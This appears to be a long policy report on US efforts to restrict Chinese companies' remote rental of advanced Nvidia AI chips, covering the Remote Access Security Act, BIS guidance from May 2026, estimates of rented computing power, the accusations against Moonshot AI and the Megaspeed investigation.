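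ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes that the exporter takes the legal risk of certifying facts it learns from its customer. BIS expected 100 extra applications a year and 28.3 hours of extra paperwork for all of them, or about 17 minutes each. That is too little time to collect a cloud company's list of tenants, let alone verify it.

The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and reported in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). The total includes both Nvidia and AMD chips and counts approvals, not deliveries. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, and Tan describes Beijing's response to the offer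 as lukewarm. The conditions on remote users may therefore have applied in practice to far fewer chips than BIS approved.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Such conditions still did not cover most data centres in Malaysia. In April 2025, Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act to let BIS regulate the rental itself. An earlier version had passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the new bill by 51 votes to none. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records.

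The House text of US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under American jurisdiction through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is located. The commerce secretary must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. As Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains, the bill would allow BIS to extend existing controls to remote use of American goods, software and technology, not just AI chips.

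The bill would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, but it does not ban any rental by itself. BIS would still have to decide which chips, users and amounts of computing power needed a licence. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, claims that the bill would stop adversaries from reaching controlled chips. That would be true only if BIS used its new power and enforced its rules.

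The bill would make the biggest difference for chips inside the United States, where BIS has no export licence to attach conditions to. The House definition covers these chips because it depends on the user being foreign and in a different place from the chips. With this power, BIS could have required a licence for ByteDance's reported rental of Oracle's chips in the United States.

BIS could punish providers and users who broke its rules. Under the existing law, the maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation, according to Compute Law Blog, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. For a rental as large as Datasection's Osaka contract, the limit would be more than $800 million. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

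The bill is less clear about how careful a provider would have to be. Its definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but grammatically those words describe the foreign user's access, not the provider's checks. BIS would have to work out what they mean for a cloud company that overlooked a customer's Chinese parent company. For criminal cases, the bill keeps the existing, stricter standard of intent. BIS would also have to keep two congressional committees informed of its plans, but would not need their approval.

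### The narrower Senate bill

On 17 December, Republican senators David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons had introduced their own version, US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). It would give BIS much less power.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Any foreign person | Governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies based there or with an ultimate parent there, and people under those governments' jurisdiction |
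| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States |
| Service | Any network connection | Rented cloud infrastructure |
| Items | Anything under American export jurisdiction | Only items on BIS's control list |
| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

Both bills would reach chips in American data centres, but the Senate definition requires the user to be abroad, so it would not cover a ByteDance engineer who logged in from an office in California. The test of "demonstrated" risk could matter even more. The senators' examples include training a model that makes it much easier to build biological weapons, and surveillance that undermines human rights. BIS might find it hard to show that a Shanghai company training an ordinary commercial chatbot posed a comparable risk.

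Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor of the House bill, told the House that it covered users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and gave examples of dangerous use similar to the senators'. Those limits are in the Senate bill, but the text before the House covered every foreign person.

The Senate has passed neither version. The House bill has been with the Senate Banking Committee since January 2026, and both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In June, Lawler offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the defence bill the House passed contained no comparable chip provisions.

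Part of the idea may still become law through another bill. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions, backed by McCormick, against Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval the act needed to go into the final defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass. By then BIS had issued its own rule under its existing powers.

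### The arguments over restricting cloud access

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, made the simplest argument for the bill in the House debate when he said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The argument is strong for training, because a developer in Shanghai ends up with the same model whether it owns or rents the chips. The provider can close a tenant's account, but it cannot retrieve model weights the tenant has already downloaded.

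The objection that American intelligence agencies would lose information applies mainly to rentals from American cloud companies. Even there, the agencies might learn more about the size and timing of a Chinese developer's work than about its content. A rule that covered only foreign data centres might help the agencies by pushing Chinese developers towards American ones. Tan sees this likely shift as a reason to close both routes at once. The agencies could also lose their legal authority for this kind of collection. In November 2026 Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, was urging Congress to reauthorise Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which permits it.

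Nvidia mainly objects that it would lose sales. It says that it has already lost the Chinese market to export controls and that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next", according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. Operators in Southeast Asia would probably build less without Chinese tenants. But as long as AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else, so the operators would bear most of the loss.

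A longer-term worry is that customers will switch to Chinese chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a politician who voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions recalls that foreign manufacturers then began selling satellites with no American parts because the American rules did not apply to them. The writer fears the same will happen with AI chips and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

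The satellite example is a fair warning about what rules on foreign data centres could do over a decade. The Huawei figures are weak evidence about cloud restrictions, because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips throughout those six months and BIS was approving H200 exports for most of that time. Beijing has also required Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips, which could by itself explain the growth. Tan is less concerned about this year's sales than about standards. If operators in Southeast Asia moved to Chinese hardware, their governments might also adopt Chinese technical standards and data rules.

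China could also retaliate. Before the one-year truce, it imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports in response to American tariffs and the American decision to extend export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries. China controls 93 per cent of the world's magnet manufacturing, and American defence companies depend on these magnets, so new restrictions could do serious damage.

Supporters answer that cloud restrictions would give Washington leverage. A Chinese company that can rent Blackwells has little reason to accept intrusive conditions on the weaker H200, but an H200 licence would be much more valuable to it if it could not rent. Tan notes that the Remote Access Security Act could serve as a threat even if BIS never wrote a rule under it. That would partly answer the objection that the United States can cut off cloud access only once.

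Cloud companies would have to do most of the work of checking customers. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) warns of significant disruption to how these companies have handled compliance for nearly twenty years. Tenants can use shell companies, disguise their location with virtual private networks, or split a training run between data centres so that no provider sees its full size. Governments in Southeast Asia would resent American rules about data centres on their territory.

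Tan proposes concentrating on big customers. Providers would apply strict checks to organisations on the Entity List and their affiliates, and would audit other customers only above a certain amount of computing power. BIS would examine only clusters large enough to train a frontier model. This would spare the great majority of cloud customers, and a company negotiating a rental of 15,000 chips can easily afford to investigate its tenant. Restrictions are therefore much easier to justify for large training clusters than for small accounts. However, a threshold does not solve the problem of resellers such as NowNaw, because a provider may need their help to identify even a very large tenant.

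### The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries

While Congress was considering rentals, BIS had to clarify its rules on purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. These subsidiaries had been subject to a licence requirement since 2023, but in the Diffusion Rule BIS had merged the part covering the strongest chips into a new worldwide requirement. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some companies wondered whether the older requirement still applied.

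The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, confirms that advanced chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau still need a licence, wherever the company itself is. BIS had suspended enforcement only for other buyers.

Some suppliers may have acted on the opposite assumption for almost a year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia might have been receiving the best American chips, though it was unclear how many. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* repeats a claim that the total was in the hundreds of thousands. Clusters such as the one Aolani planned make that total conceivable, but they are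 a different category because a non-Chinese company bought the chips.

BIS left the definition of an ultimate parent unclear. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, lawyers had been asking since 2023 whether a company could have more than one, and the guidance does not settle the question. At one point BIS uses the plural, "ultimate parent companies". If a company can have more than one ultimate parent, Indosat could be a restricted buyer through its Hong Kong owner, even without a Chinese tenant.

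BIS also said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using or servicing chips they already had. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* interprets this to include chips that had arrived without a required licence. The concession did not make the original sales lawful, and BIS reminded companies how to report their own violations.

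In the guidance, BIS described the requirement in one place as covering exports "to" Chinese-owned companies and in another as covering chips "for" them, but did not explain whether a company that rented chips counted. It was not until November that BIS published its view that "for" included a data centre's main remote user. So in June 2026 a supplier clearly needed a licence to deliver B200s to Spring, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore, but under the rules as most companies understood them, Nscale could keep renting Spring the 2,304 B200s already in Norway.

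## June to early November 2026: how much computing power was rented, and why Washington's view changed

When BIS clarified its rules for Chinese subsidiaries at the end of May 2026, the public knew of rental deals mainly through news reports and company filings. These sources revealed individual clusters, such as INF Tech's in Jakarta and the ones Datasection was building for Tencent, but not how much computing power Chinese companies rented in total. Several researchers tried to estimate the total, most of them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the computing power of a mixed stock of chips.

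### A floor and a ceiling

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips supplied between 2022 and the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers reduces the total to 9 million. This figure is a ceiling because it assumes that Chinese customers rent all of the remaining capacity.

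The lower figure comes from deals that journalists have reported. King thinks the real number is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. But the figure excludes any deal that stayed private, and it can include planned clusters that are never built.

The range is wide because cloud companies do not disclose how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. King knows of none that gives this figure to the public or the US government. An error of one percentage point in the assumed Chinese share of the 9 million H100-equivalents changes the total by 90,000, more than the whole cluster that Aolani planned for ByteDance.

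Disclosure by the cloud companies would help, but they know only their direct customers. According to documents that Bloomberg reviewed and The Next Web describes, Alibaba gets access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a Singapore shell company. Alibaba ultimately owns the Cayman Islands company that controls the shell. An operator that sorted its customers by billing address would count Alibaba as Singaporean. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says its estimate took far too much guesswork, and argues that the government should be able to look into cloud companies' operations even if it doesn't plan to obstruct them. BIS's unfinished proposal of January 2024 would have supplied part of that information, at least for large training runs on American clouds.

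### A quarter of China's computing power, or a fifth

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. As reported by Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, IFP expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. It adds up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity. ServerNews gives the numbers behind the shares, which allow a check:

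2026: 1.0 million rented ÷ 4.6 million in total = 22 per cent

2027: 2.8 million rented ÷ 8.8 million in total = 32 per cent

So the "quarter" is rounded up somewhat. The forecast for 2027 matters more for policy, because renting would account for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents China would add that year. IFP expects about 65 per cent of China's computing power in 2027 to come from American-designed chips, and roughly half of that share to be rented.

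The rented share for 2026 depends heavily on the rental figure. The other sources of computing power that IFP counts total 3.6 million H100-equivalents. The share would be 16 per cent using King's rental figure of 670,000 instead of IFP's one million, and 36 per cent using two million.

Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that IFP attributes a further fifth of China's supply to smuggled chips, which would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has a central estimate of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. Those inputs came from indictments and press investigations, so this estimate also depends on which cases have become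 public.

In April 2026, analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimated that remote access accounted for more than a third of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November, lowers the estimate to about a fifth.

| Estimate | Rented capacity, in H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 1 million | More than a third |
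| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the lower end | Not given |
| IFP, for the end of 2026 | 1 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About a fifth |
| IFP, for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 32% |

ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing power rose from one million in April to 1.2 million in November, even though the rented share of China's total fell from more than a third to a fifth. Those figures imply a total of under 3 million in April and around 6 million in November. China cannot plausibly have doubled its computing power in seven months, so most of the change must come from ChinaTalk's new model of the chips China has at home. Researchers disagree much more about those chips than about the rented ones. Their agreement on renting is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely on many of the same press reports and on Epoch AI's data.

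Power capacity provides a rough check on the other estimates. ChinaTalk cites a forecast by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that overseas leasing by the big Chinese cloud companies would double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, which implies a little under 2 gigawatts at the time of the forecast. If cooling and other overheads take a quarter of the power, the rest could run about 1.2 million H100s, or enough B200s to match about 1.9 million H100s. Some of this leased capacity may still be empty or hold ordinary servers. The result is similar to the other estimates, which suggests that they are not far too high.

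For training, ChinaTalk puts the rented share above a fifth, because rented chips tend to be in bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones. It estimates that rented capacity makes up about a third of the computing power Chinese developers could use to train their most advanced models, but describes its numbers as illustrative.

### ByteDance's cluster and everything China was due to acquire

Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, forecast how many chips China would acquire during 2026. He left out rented chips because the tenant never owns them. He estimated a total of about 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure would fall between 150,000 and 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to make up about 60 per cent and Huawei's domestically produced chips about 25 per cent. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies in breach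 of the rules.

SemiAnalysis expected ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle, in Southeast Asia, to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents in the summer of 2026. That one rented cluster would then have nearly four-fifths of the computing power that Grunewald expected all of China to acquire that year. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had already described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google.

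The comparison has since become more lopsided because Beijing effectively blocked H200 imports. Without those chips, Grunewald's central estimate falls to about 128,000, below the bottom of his range. Chinese companies found some substitutes. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are normally used for games and design and fall just under the export limits.

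Converting B300s into H100s adds another uncertainty. By TPP, a B300 counts as 3.4 H100s, so ByteDance's cluster would equal about 850,000 H100s. But the B300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, it is only about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the cluster would equal about 570,000. Even the smaller number is more than half of IFP's estimate of all the computing power China rents.

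An Oracle cluster that large is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's count of known sites. ChinaTalk finds that three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of these data centres and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam accounts for most of the remaining 6 per cent, which would be well under 100,000 H100-equivalents. Oracle may rent space from one of the Johor hosts, the cluster may be unfinished, or the SemiAnalysis figure may be too high.

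ChinaTalk estimates that the Johor and Batam sites together added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. The link to China is partly inferred from company accounts. DayOne, for instance, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer it describes as a technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this customer is ByteDance, which seems the most likely candidate.

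### The accusation against Moonshot

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well as the latest American models on some tests. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of using restricted chips and of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

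Accounts of the chip allegation against Moonshot differ slightly. Hamit (2026) reports that Moonshot allegedly acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 processors and accessed similar hardware in Thailand, "potentially" to train its models. Infobae combines these into one allegation, that Moonshot acquired the servers and used them in Thailand.

Because Moonshot's headquarters are in China, anyone who supplied it with GB300 servers needed a licence, wherever the servers were, as BIS had confirmed in its guidance of 31 May. But if Moonshot only logged in to servers that a Thai company owned, most lawyers would have considered the rental lawful in July 2026. Kratsios seems to have alleged both a purchase and remote access, and only the purchase would be a clear violation.

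Kratsios attributed the allegations to information held by the US government. He did not identify the party in Thailand, so outsiders had no contract, shipment record or data centre to check. Moonshot did not comment at the time. It later denied that K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's design, according to Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

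### Twenty thousand chips from Alibaba

Later in July, Bloomberg gave a different account of Moonshot's computing power. According to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Moonshot trained and ran its Kimi models, including K3, on about 20,000 Nvidia H200 chips under an agreement with Alibaba, one of its main investors. H200s are a generation older than the Blackwells in Kratsios's accusation.

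Alibaba called the claim that it had supplied H200s to Moonshot "completely groundless". It neither denied supplying 20,000 Nvidia chips nor said which model they were. Twenty thousand H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia sold in China until late 2023, could finish the illustrative training run of 10^25 operations in about two weeks. The same number of H20s, which are much weaker, would take more than three months.

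The legal position also depends on facts Bloomberg's sources did not supply. Alibaba could have bought H800s lawfully before the 2023 rule took effect. From January 2026 it could have received H200s in China under a licence, and Moonshot, an ordinary commercial tenant, would not have been among the barred users. H200s at an Alibaba subsidiary in Malaysia would have been subject to a presumption of licence denial, unless Alibaba was renting them from someone else.

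The two accounts are compatible. A company can train a model on one cluster and use another for experiments, later training or serving customers. A person familiar with Moonshot's procurement told Bloomberg that the company also had access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, though it was unclear whether it was renting them or had bought them without permission. The accounts would conflict only if the White House had said definitively that Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand, but it qualified its claim with "potentially".

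A later analysis supports the view that Moonshot used Blackwells for training. In November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that six leading models from four Chinese developers bore signs of Blackwell chips. Singh lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. If DePue is right about DeepSeek, the company was no longer relying only on the older Nvidia chips it had stockpiled in China. But the signs in a model don't show who owned the chips, so they can't be used to tell a lawful rental from smuggling.

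Moonshot appears to depend heavily on computing power abroad. A person familiar with its operations told reporters cited by Feng that losing all of it could lengthen the gap between major releases from about six months to more than a year. Such a delay would be surprising if Alibaba's 20,000 chips were in China and were used for most of the training, but less surprising if some of them were in Malaysia.

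### BIS starts to map the rentals

Before July the Commerce Department had shown little interest in stopping rentals. It had withdrawn the Diffusion Rule and then shelved several drafts of its own, including one meant to address smuggling by curbing chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. In the days after Kratsios's post, which Commerce had not coordinated with the White House, BIS's enforcement officials began reviewing how Chinese AI companies reached Nvidia hardware abroad. Bloomberg reported the review in August, and The Next Web describes the two lists of countries the officials were drawing up.

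One list covered countries whose black markets sent restricted chips to China. Export enforcement routinely dealt with such smuggling, and pressure on these countries had produced results before. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require permits for exporting AI chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. The permits may not explain the whole fall, and they would not have affected a tenant in Beijing who used chips that stayed in Johor.

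The other list covered countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. This was a strange project for enforcement officials because most lawyers thought the conduct they were recording was legal. It was also unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts without the Remote Access Security Act. BIS could use a list of countries to decide where to direct a new rule, but it would still need the tenants' names to apply one.

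K3 changed the politics because it weakened a common reason for tolerating rentals, that Chinese developers would stay safely behind while paying American companies and their customers. The Next Web overstates the case when it treats the model as proof that Chinese companies could legally get access to Blackwells, since Bloomberg reports that Alibaba supplied older chips. K3's test scores are also poor evidence about hardware. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China's developers are about six and a half months behind, when computing power alone would put them about 13 months behind, and attributes much of the difference to distillation. A strong Chinese model could therefore result from copying, better design or more chips. Each calls for a different response from Washington, and only the last relates to cloud rental.

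BIS's treatment of purchases made the gap in the rules harder to defend. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, ChinaTalk reports, citing documents that the House disclosed on 19 November. Those chips would have had roughly as much computing power as the whole rented pool. BIS returned the applications without acting on them, but both companies could still rent more advanced chips in the same countries.

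Restricting rentals would also be expensive for American companies. The large American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and much of the region's new capacity is for Chinese customers.

### Moonshot looks for chips in Europe

CNBC, citing four unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot had tried during 2026 to rent more Blackwell chips in European data centres. In Infobae's account of the report, one source said the talks concerned clusters of 8,000 or more chips and continued after Kratsios posted the White House's accusation. None of the four said Moonshot had signed a deal.

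Two of the sources said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. A third knew of interest in clusters for training as well. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* also gives inference as the main purpose. Inference can run on many separate groups of chips, so a developer that needs capacity only for inference can choose from more operators. But an operator cannot rely on the stated purpose, because a tenant with 8,000 connected Blackwells could switch from inference to training without moving any hardware.

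One source said that under a proposed arrangement Moonshot would pay 30 to 50 per cent more up front than a non-Chinese customer. The operators and their lenders wanted protection in case Washington banned such rentals, a risk Datasection had also covered in its contracts.

At the $3.09 per chip-hour in Datasection's Osaka contract, 8,000 Blackwells would cost about $217 million a year. If an ordinary customer paid three months in advance, or $54 million, Moonshot would pay $16 million to $27 million more than that. The extra money equals four to six and a half weeks of rent, enough to cover only a short gap between tenants.

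Infobae reports an increase in the upfront payment but does not give the total price. If Moonshot paid more upfront and correspondingly less later, it would only be lending the operator money. A higher total price would be a premium charged to Chinese customers, of the kind described in the first section under arbitrage.

### Nvidia asks for a non-Chinese majority

In the same week as CNBC's report, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had asked cloud companies that rent out its chips to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware describes the request as a limit of 49 per cent of capacity for Chinese customers. The two versions are equivalent only if Chinese customers' share of services equals their share of capacity. If services are measured by revenue, an operator could rent most of its AI chips to Chinese customers and still meet the 51 per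 cent threshold by selling enough storage or other services to non-Chinese customers.

Several operators in the known cases would have had trouble with the request. Spring, ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, supplied about 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Datasection earned about 91 per cent of its revenue from NowNaw in the year to March 2026, but NowNaw is a Japanese company, so Datasection could have reported its revenue as almost entirely non-Chinese unless Nvidia insisted on classifying it by final user.

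The request hardly constrained the largest operators. A company with 600,000 chips could rent 250,000 of them to ByteDance and remain well within the limit, while a small neocloud with one 2,000-chip cluster could not rent all of it to ByteDance. A percentage limit reduces an operator's dependence on Chinese tenants, but it has much less effect on how much computing power those tenants can rent in total, because they can spread their orders across several operators or go to a bigger one.

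Nvidia may have had the words "for an entity" in mind. An operator with mostly non-Chinese customers can more easily argue that it did not buy its chips for a Chinese company. BIS later read those words as covering a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, although its November rule also requires licences for far smaller rentals. Nvidia's spokesman did not publicly explain the figure, saying only that the United States could not win the AI race if the world's infrastructure depended on foreign chips. Chip sellers set stricter limits after the November rule came out.

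American officials also began to influence individual contracts. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but ChinaTalk reports that it cancelled the lease in early November after officials expressed concern. BIS had not yet published a rule requiring Oracle to cancel.

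## Megaspeed, 2023 to December 2026: an approved Nvidia partner under investigation

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within about two years of taking its present name. There is good evidence that it rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba, which most companies at the time understood to be lawful. The US government also suspects it of smuggling chips to China. Nobody has proved this in public, and by late November 2026 prosecutors had not charged the company.

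The case became front-page news when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed who is not related to him. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. American officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and no court has established it. Most of the evidence about Megaspeed's chips does not depend on the affair or the alleged intelligence work.

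### A Chinese subsidiary becomes a Singaporean company

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to the company filings described in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). It was the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments. In 2023, 7Road sold the Singapore company to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le. The Singapore company became Megaspeed that March, with Huang as managing director.

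In November 2023 Huang Le Ltd. sold Megaspeed to Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded weeks earlier and owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

Megaspeed was sold to Swiftdata in November, the month BIS's rule on Chinese parent companies took effect. Under the rule, suppliers would have needed a licence to send Megaspeed H100s if 7Road had still owned it. 7Road had sold it months before BIS announced the rule, so that sale cannot have been a response to it. The sale to Swiftdata could have been, since it replaced an owner with obvious Chinese connections, but there is no direct evidence of the motive.

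Tan is hard to find. New York Times reporters who went to his shell company's address found an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach him. *The Megaspeed Mystery* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) traced another of his companies to a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of it. A human resources manager at Megaspeed said that most of its directors were based in China and that Tan never came to the office.

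If Megaspeed was run from Shanghai, investigators could argue that its real headquarters was there. If it was, the chips would have needed licences regardless of who rented them. A director's home address does not decide where a company has its headquarters. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, describes a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, which is far from showing that the company's headquarters was in Shanghai.

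### Three totals for the hardware

Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from nothing to $294 million. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. Its 2024 cash-flow statement records less than $1 million spent on investing activities, which suggests that customers or suppliers financed most of the equipment, or that Megaspeed did not book the servers as an investment.

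Much of the hardware went to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary that Megaspeed set up in early 2024. Reporters who visited its address on the shipping records found a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. Most of the advanced chips in those records came from Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied the Jakarta racks. A June 2024 shipment contained $25.4 million worth of servers with H800 chips. Nvidia had made the H800 for China, but exporting it there had required a licence since November 2023, so this may have been stock that could no longer be sold there.

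Published totals for Megaspeed's purchases range from $2 billion (The New York Times) to $13.3 billion, with Bloomberg's total in between. The $13.3 billion figure comes from internal documents that Reuters reviewed, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*.

| Total | What it counts | Period | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | More than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix | June 2024 to June 2025 | Malaysian trade records |
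| At least $4.6 billion, for about 136,000 chips | Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware | 2023 to November 2025 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs data |
| $13.3 billion | 110 approvals of orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans | 2024 and 2025 | Megaspeed's internal documents |

These totals are consistent with each other. The lowest covers one subsidiary in one country, and the shipments had stopped by late July 2025. The other $2.6 billion in Bloomberg's total must therefore be mostly imports into Indonesia, imports by other affiliates, or Malaysian shipments missing from the first set of records. C4ADS also uses the $4.6 billion figure but dates it from 2022.

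The $4.6 billion is the best available estimate of what Megaspeed imported. The $13.3 billion total does not measure hardware received, because it could include both Megaspeed's order for servers and a customer's deposit on the same servers. Some orders may also never have been delivered, because Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

### Renting to Alibaba

Alibaba is the only Chinese tenant that the reports name. *MegaSpeed*, an entry by Nanos, Nishball and Patel in SemiAnalysis's ratings of cloud companies, calls Alibaba the primary customer. Nanos, Nishball and Patel could not get access to any Megaspeed cloud service for testing, as one would expect if a few large tenants had reserved the capacity. Megaspeed's human resources manager told reporters that most of its clients were Chinese.

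Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company founded in July 2023 and directly owned by a Cayman Islands company in the Alibaba group. Apex is evidently the Singapore shell company in the Bloomberg documents from the previous section. Corporate records obtained for The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* show that on 18 June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged equipment and other assets to Apex as security for its obligations. The H800 shipment left Los Angeles nine days later.

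A person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. How much of that went to Megaspeed is unknown. The *Financial Times* reported that Apex also lent money to Speedmatrix in June 2024. The advance payments and the loan probably explain how a company with $5.7 million in cash could import billions of dollars' worth of servers.

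The internal documents suggest roughly how much of the cost Alibaba covered. They record a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems, both in dealings with Apex. Both amounts come to about $3.45 million per system. Indosat paid about $3.1 million for each of its 72-chip racks in Jakarta, so these systems were probably racks of the same kind. If so, the 440 systems would contain nearly 32,000 chips, almost as many as the cluster that Aolani planned for ByteDance.

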